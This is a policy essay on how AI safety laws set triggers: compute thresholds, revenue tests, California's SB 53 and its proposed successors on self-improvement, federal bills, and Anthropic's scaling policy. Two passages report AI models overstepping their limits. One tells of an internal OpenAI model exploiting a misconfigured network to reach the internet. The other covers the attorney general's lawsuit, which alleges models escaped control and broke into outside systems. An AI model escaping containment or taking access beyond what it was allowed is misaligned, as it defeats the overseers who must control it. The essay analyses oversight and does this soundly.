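The question of where to set the compute threshold reached Congress in autumn 2026. In October the investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

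Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that the leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵. Sacks argued that the costs would protect rich laboratories from competition, because those laboratories could absorb them while smaller companies would struggle.

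Sacks has a point about cost. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, compared with $1.4 billion for 10²⁷. Many start-ups can raise $14 million, and newer chips will reduce the price further. Heim and Koessler had expected a high threshold to exempt small companies automatically, but a threshold of 10²⁵ no longer does so.

But the fact that the leading models use more training compute does not show that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is too low. At Epoch's estimated rate of progress, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 would perform about as well as one that needed 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023, which is more than twice the threshold in Biden's order. If models of that ability were worth watching then, anyone who wants to raise the threshold has to explain why they no longer are. Evidence that these models turned out to be fairly harmless, or that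 defences have improved, would be a good reason to raise it, but a comparison with the latest models does not establish either.

The worry about incumbents is harder to settle. Anthropic would face little burden from rules it already mostly follows, and could gain if rivals had to spend money on compliance. It could also believe the rules are necessary. Whichever motive is stronger, lawmakers can keep a low compute threshold and exempt small companies separately, as SB 53 does for its fuller duties.

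### Revenue, spending and the whole company

California added the revenue test during the bill's passage. A State Assembly committee first proposed a minimum of $100 million a year, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law set it at $500 million. Revenue is easier to check than compute because accountants already audit it. The test includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large group does not qualify as small.

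The disadvantage is that revenue measures success in selling things, which may have little to do with danger. Four invented companies show how the possible tests differ:

| Company | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Annual spending on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI developer | 10²⁷ FLOP | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| New laboratory with wealthy investors | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None | $2 billion |
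| Start-up | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $20 million | $30 million |
| Supermarket chain with its own model | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $50 billion | $100 million |

The EU's threshold would cover all four, although the start-up and the supermarket could try to show that their models are well behind the best. California's law would cover the first two but require a full safety framework only from the established developer. The new laboratory would escape the stricter duties despite training its model with fifty times as much compute as the EU's threshold. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, is a real company of this kind, having raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

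A revenue test on its own would be worse, since it would cover the supermarket and miss the laboratory. A test based on research spending of, say, $1 billion a year would cover the developer and the laboratory and leave out the other two. It would also need counting rules, because companies would have to separate AI research from ordinary software work. It would miss any company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and such companies may become more common as training methods improve.

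Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a trigger of this kind in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They criticise both regulation based on individual models and the usual alternative, regulating how people use AI, which can be even more onerous. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, and identify them by something like research spending. The duties would apply to the company as a whole.

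A company-based trigger makes most sense for duties that are not specific to one model. A company's whistleblower protections and office security, for example, do not depend on which model is involved. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for examining whole organisations because harm can come from how a company handles its models, even ones it never releases. A law could use a company-based trigger for these duties and still require tests of particular models.

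Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible measure. It would suit harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. But the number is only known after release, and it would be very low for a model that one criminal group uses to attack a power grid.

Another option is to define the frontier relative to other models. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Kumar and Manning considered a version based on compute, which would cover models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify through 2028, while the number crossing a fixed compute threshold would grow faster every year. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation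 develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

A relative definition would answer Sacks's complaint, because its threshold rises automatically with the leading models. But it would release each model from regulation after a year or two, even if the model could still help someone build a weapon. It would also make the law harder to plan around, because a developer can calculate before training whether a run will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but cannot know how large a rival's run will be by the time it finishes. Legislators still seem to prefer a fixed number, which they can combine with other tests. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new California bill, AB 1, that would build on SB 53.

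## AI rules that combine a fixed trigger with judgement

California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for which developers it covers, but lets those developers choose most of their own safety measures. Kaplow's model supports this division when many companies need to know whether a law covers them. Only a few need to know what safety requires of them, and nobody can yet specify that in full.

### Principles first, rules later

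In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues discuss how specific frontier developers' duties should be. Lawmakers could adopt a principle, or standard, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", or a rule, such as a requirement to test every model for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Schuett and colleagues accept the usual arguments for and against each, and think principles suit a regulator who isn't sure which behaviour would best serve the goal.

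They recommend starting with principles and becoming more rule-based over time, perhaps at different speeds for different requirements. In the meantime, regulators should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up regulators' expertise. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

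The third assumption is the most debatable, because the companies that know most about safety also gain most from a lenient reading of a principle. Close oversight is meant to deal with this, so a government that adopts the principles but postpones the oversight hasn't really followed the proposal. Australia's nursing-home standards weakened in a similar way.

California also adopted the flexible part first. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added outside audits to SB 53. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers would be "defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to publish and follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The final law omitted the audits.

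Some duties may be ready to become rules. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally cautious about new regulation but supports concrete security requirements for the computers companies use to train models. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a misconfigured network to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, and has since described measures such as cutting off live internet access and adding layers of isolation. An inspector can test whether a training system can reach the internet.

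Lorica also likes requiring companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough. On Schuett and colleagues' reasoning, lawmakers could write the duty to evaluate as a rule now, but should leave the requirement that the model be safe enough as a standard for longer.

### Three bills on one day

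California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session, as Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports. Three of them deal with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and they combine rules and judgement in different ways:

| | SB 11 | SB 27 | AB 1 |
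|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea | A temporary moratorium on self-improving AI | Limits on computing power for self-improvement, which a state agency can move | Evaluators placed inside AI companies |
| What an outsider could check | Very little without access to a company's records | Whether a company published its monthly report and evaluators verified it | Whether evaluators are in place and the company has published its safety framework |
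| What needs judgement | Which uses of AI in research count as self-improvement | How to classify computing work, and whether progress has become dangerously fast | Whether the company is managing its risks well enough |
| What could be revised | How long the pause lasts | The limits, every quarter | What the evaluators look for |

None of the three is law. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* notes that the legislature has not yet considered SB 27, and the session does not begin in earnest until 4 January 2027. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring SB 27 and AB 1. Governor Gavin Newsom and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new AI measures, but that does not commit them to signing any of these.

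### A moratorium and its definition

SB 11, the simplest of the three to describe, is part of a package in which legislators combine a moratorium with other safeguards. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package would also strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure that companies have emergency plans for shutting down unsafe AI.

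The bill faces the same difficulty as any ban on self-improvement. Writing about such proposals a month before the bill appeared, Lorica distinguishes an AI system that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the process for finding further improvements. An AI agent that rewrites a program so that it prepares training data 5 per cent faster looks like the first kind. If the agent then runs 200 experiments and selects the best results for the next model, it is closer to the second. An engineer might ask for both in the same afternoon, using the same tool. Lorica doubts that anyone could say what a ban would prohibit without a clear, enforceable definition.

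Even with a clear definition, outsiders could not see violations of a moratorium, just as they could not see violations of a limit on training compute. A moratorium would therefore also need inspectors or employees willing to report violations.

Legislators would also have to decide how the pause ends. Anyone can tell when a fixed end date has passed, but the danger may be just as great the next day. If the pause instead lasts until safeguards are adequate, somebody has to judge whether they are.

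### A speed limit that moves

CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes SB 27 as enacting "speed limits", an easily understood phrase that makes the bill sound like the kind of rule people expect to win. But a state agency could change SB 27's limits every three months, so they could be less stable than the road limits that drivers rely on.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* describes a bill from Senator Josh Becker that would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power a company could use for self-improvement, and would make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. The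 Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits each quarter.

Accounts differ on how much of this would happen automatically. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills*, the agency could step in only after finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Data Governance Signal adds that the agency would have to consider less burdensome options first. The difference matters because companies would have to comply with a cap that applied from the first day unless someone relaxed it, whereas if the agency had to make findings first, they could carry on until it did and could dispute the findings.

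A cap on the *share* of computing power used for self-improvement would have to change over time, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and may use 20 per cent of them, or 40,000, for self-improvement. A year later it has 400,000 chips, so the same cap allows 80,000. Suppose also that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated for training language models. Each chip then achieves about 2.8 times as much as a year before, so under the same cap the company could do about 5.7 times as much self-improvement work (2 × 2.83). To hold the amount steady, the agency would have to lower the cap from 20 to about 3.5 per cent over the year, a cut of roughly a third every quarter.

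A cap that looks strict on paper could have little effect within a year or two if nobody adjusted it. Companies would lobby harder over the adjustment than over any other part of the scheme. An agency would have to defend an unpopular decision four times a year if it cut the cap by a third each quarter, but it could let the limit weaken by doing nothing, without having to announce it.

The cap depends on sorting computing work into categories, and companies could argue over where their work belongs. An experiment that shows how a model represents false statements might help researchers both detect deception and build a better model. If the law required companies to use a minimum share of their computing power to reduce risk, they would have good reason to label that experiment as safety research. Evaluators could check that it used 1,000 chip-hours far more easily than they could check the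 label. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon has mixed feelings about it, partly because Roon worries about using shares of computing power as a measure.

The waiting period is easier to verify, since a company's records should show when a new model first worked on the next one. Its benefit is less certain, because it depends on whether someone uses the time to look for the right dangers. Lorica is unconvinced by earlier proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for its own research, because the public doesn't have access to the company's training systems and may never expose the risks of giving a model that access. Lorica does think short delays to finish safety tests are a reasonable compromise.

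Becker's case for the bill is that competition between developers leaves too little time for safety checks. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of the bill, likewise said that nobody has time for basic safety practices and that companies are not willing to risk falling behind. A limit that binds every leading developer addresses this pressure more directly than a duty on each of them to be careful. Becker expects SB 27 to cover five companies, which he did not name.

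Mowshowitz would not have supported such a bill a year earlier because he feared that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks AI self-improvement could be less than a year away and that California has to accept this risk. Someone who expects slower progress could reasonably oppose such a bill, since giving an agency these powers would be just as dangerous but less urgent.

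### Evaluators inside the company

AB 1 comes from Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that added audits to SB 53. Mowshowitz summarises it as SB 53 with evaluators inside companies, real enforcement and generally tougher requirements. It would also add self-improvement to the catastrophic risks developers must manage, and lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. Mowshowitz says the restrictions that matter in AB 1 and SB 27 would still apply only to frontier companies.

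Supporters' best argument for inside access comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI. In November 2026 Bonta sued the company, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor tests of its models. He said experimental versions had escaped its control that summer and broken into systems including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models got access to outside networks. The victim of a break-in may notice it, but outsiders can't count the incidents that a company contains or fails to report.

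Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that publishing documents cannot by itself show whether a company is safe, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to interview staff and to see training processes, internal decisions, and records of how a company allocates its computing power. They think auditors should also choose their own criteria instead of only checking against the company's, and should treat a finding as expired once its assumptions no longer hold.

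This kind of arrangement relies heavily on judgement, though a law could add simple requirements. Anyone can check whether a company has let an evaluator in. The evaluator can also record whether the company refused a request for documents, but it is much harder to check whether the evaluator asked for the right documents.

An embedded evaluator adds less protection if the company supplies all the evidence. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence in an audit. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now. They recommend the lowest as a baseline and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Until auditors can do better, a mistake in a company's records could mislead both its own safety team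 and the evaluator, so that both safeguards fail at once.

Another concern is who pays the auditors. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many unsound mortgage securities received top grades. Lorica would prefer a body like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested products against independent standards. Brundage and colleagues suggest an official body to supervise the auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. These are fairly simple rules that protect the auditors' judgement. An earlier California law, SB 813, already provides a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, as described in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

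### Proposals in Congress

Each of the three main federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law as of 4 December 2026. They differ in where they place a fixed requirement.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Anyone could check whether a model had been approved, but the regulator would have to use judgement in deciding whether to approve it. Like Britain's safety-case rule for offshore platforms, this requirement would prevent a company from going ahead while safety is still being argued over, but it would make the regulator responsible for predicting what the model will do.

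Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so protection would depend mainly on evaluations and on whether the regulator is willing to use its power to block a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, includes more types of oversight. It would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. If one type of oversight failed, another might still work, but a court would assess liability only after the harm had occurred.

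A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's office. It defines superintelligence partly as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this could cover models already on sale, while a narrower reading would require somebody to decide how broad the range must be. The bill's other definition, a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, depends even more on prediction. The proposal can be stated in one sentence, but it would still need a regulator with a lot of discretion.

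### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Anthropic has been lobbying for its own federal bill. Under the draft, the government could block only models that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which draws on reporting by Politico. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the company and its models. The company could pay the evaluator as long as payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

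The two numbers closely follow the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, so they have spread in the same way as the compute threshold. They are much harder to apply because they concern harm that may never happen, whereas a compute threshold concerns something a developer has done or plans to do.

Suppose two evaluators study a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Both think an attack would kill about 5,000 people, but one puts the chance that the model leads to such an attack at 1 in 100, and the other at 1 in 50,000. The expected number of deaths is 50 on the first estimate and 0.1 on the second. Both evaluators expect an attack to far exceed 50 casualties, so the 50-casualty figure doesn't settle their dispute. Someone still has to decide how likely the harm must be before the government can act, and whose estimate to believe.

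The numbers still keep the regulator away from minor harms, which gives companies some protection against an official who dislikes a product for other reasons. But they might make the draft's trigger seem more definite than it is. As Tom's Hardware points out, the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model, so its mistaken estimates would be hard for anyone else to correct.

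### Promises with a condition

Before legislators proposed such triggers, AI companies wrote their own. Their safety policies contain commitments to take certain precautions if a model gains certain capabilities. For example, a company might promise to protect a model better against theft if it can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. These commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. A company that expects no danger for ten years should lose little by making the promise.

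The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Meta as saying it would "stop development" and OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. In 2023 Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Sanders objects that none of the companies took meaningful steps to back up these promises.

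A promise that takes effect when a model can do X still requires someone to judge whether it can. If a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with dangerous weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it introduced the stricter protections. In this case, the company used its discretion to be more careful than a literal reading of the threshold required.

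The same uncertainty could lead a company to the opposite decision. When Anthropic assessed in February 2026 whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, its automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could. They knew the work well, but their employer would face extra duties if they said yes.

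### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while its competitors carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company also said that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, because testing often could not show whether a model had crossed them. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular reports on risk.

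*Time* magazine reported that the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Both conditions require judgement by people who would have a strong interest in the answer. A company that is slightly ahead on some tests and behind on others could sincerely conclude that it is not the leader.

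The argument from competition is serious. If five companies are close together and one stops for six months, the other four still reach the dangerous level about as soon as they would have anyway, and the one that stopped has less influence over what happens next. But competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promise, and the promise was in large part meant to resist it. Outsiders have little reason to rely on a commitment that a company keeps only while doing so is easy.

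Chris Painter of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, warned in *Time* that without clear thresholds, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment when people would raise the alarm. Schelling had the same worry about limits that differ only by degree.

Stronger criticism came in November 2026, when the signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI development to speed up, so they probably disagreed about what the company should have done.

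### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met that threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

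There is a good case for counting expected acceleration, because a company may start using a new model for research within days of training it, and a rule that waits for measured acceleration could apply too late. But the date of crossing the threshold then depends on who is forecasting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is research at twice its earlier pace, that the present pace is 1.6 times, and that the policy counts anything expected within six months. Two forecasters who agree about everything that has happened so far can still disagree about whether the company has met the threshold. One who expects the pace to rise by 0.1 a month will say it has, because the pace will reach 2.0 in four months. One who expects a rise of 0.05 a month will say it has not, because that would take eight months.

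Outsiders had limited evidence for questioning the company's account. Five days before the filing, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. So even the division between observed and expected progress is open to dispute. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers to speed up. The redactions may be justified, but they leave the public unable to check either account.

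Counting expected progress was a cautious change because it made Anthropic's threshold easier to cross. But since February, Anthropic had no longer promised to stop unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. A company can weaken what it promises to do when a threshold is crossed without changing the threshold, so critics who look only at the threshold could miss this change.

SB 53 allows such changes, since a large developer can amend its safety framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. Legislators wanting a firmer commitment could write the condition and the response into law and let evaluators judge the evidence. Among the California bills, SB 27 comes closest to this because it would also bind a company's rivals and give a state agency the power to change the limits. It would not bind developers in China, so a company worried about losing ground to them would still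 have a reason to argue for looser limits each quarter.
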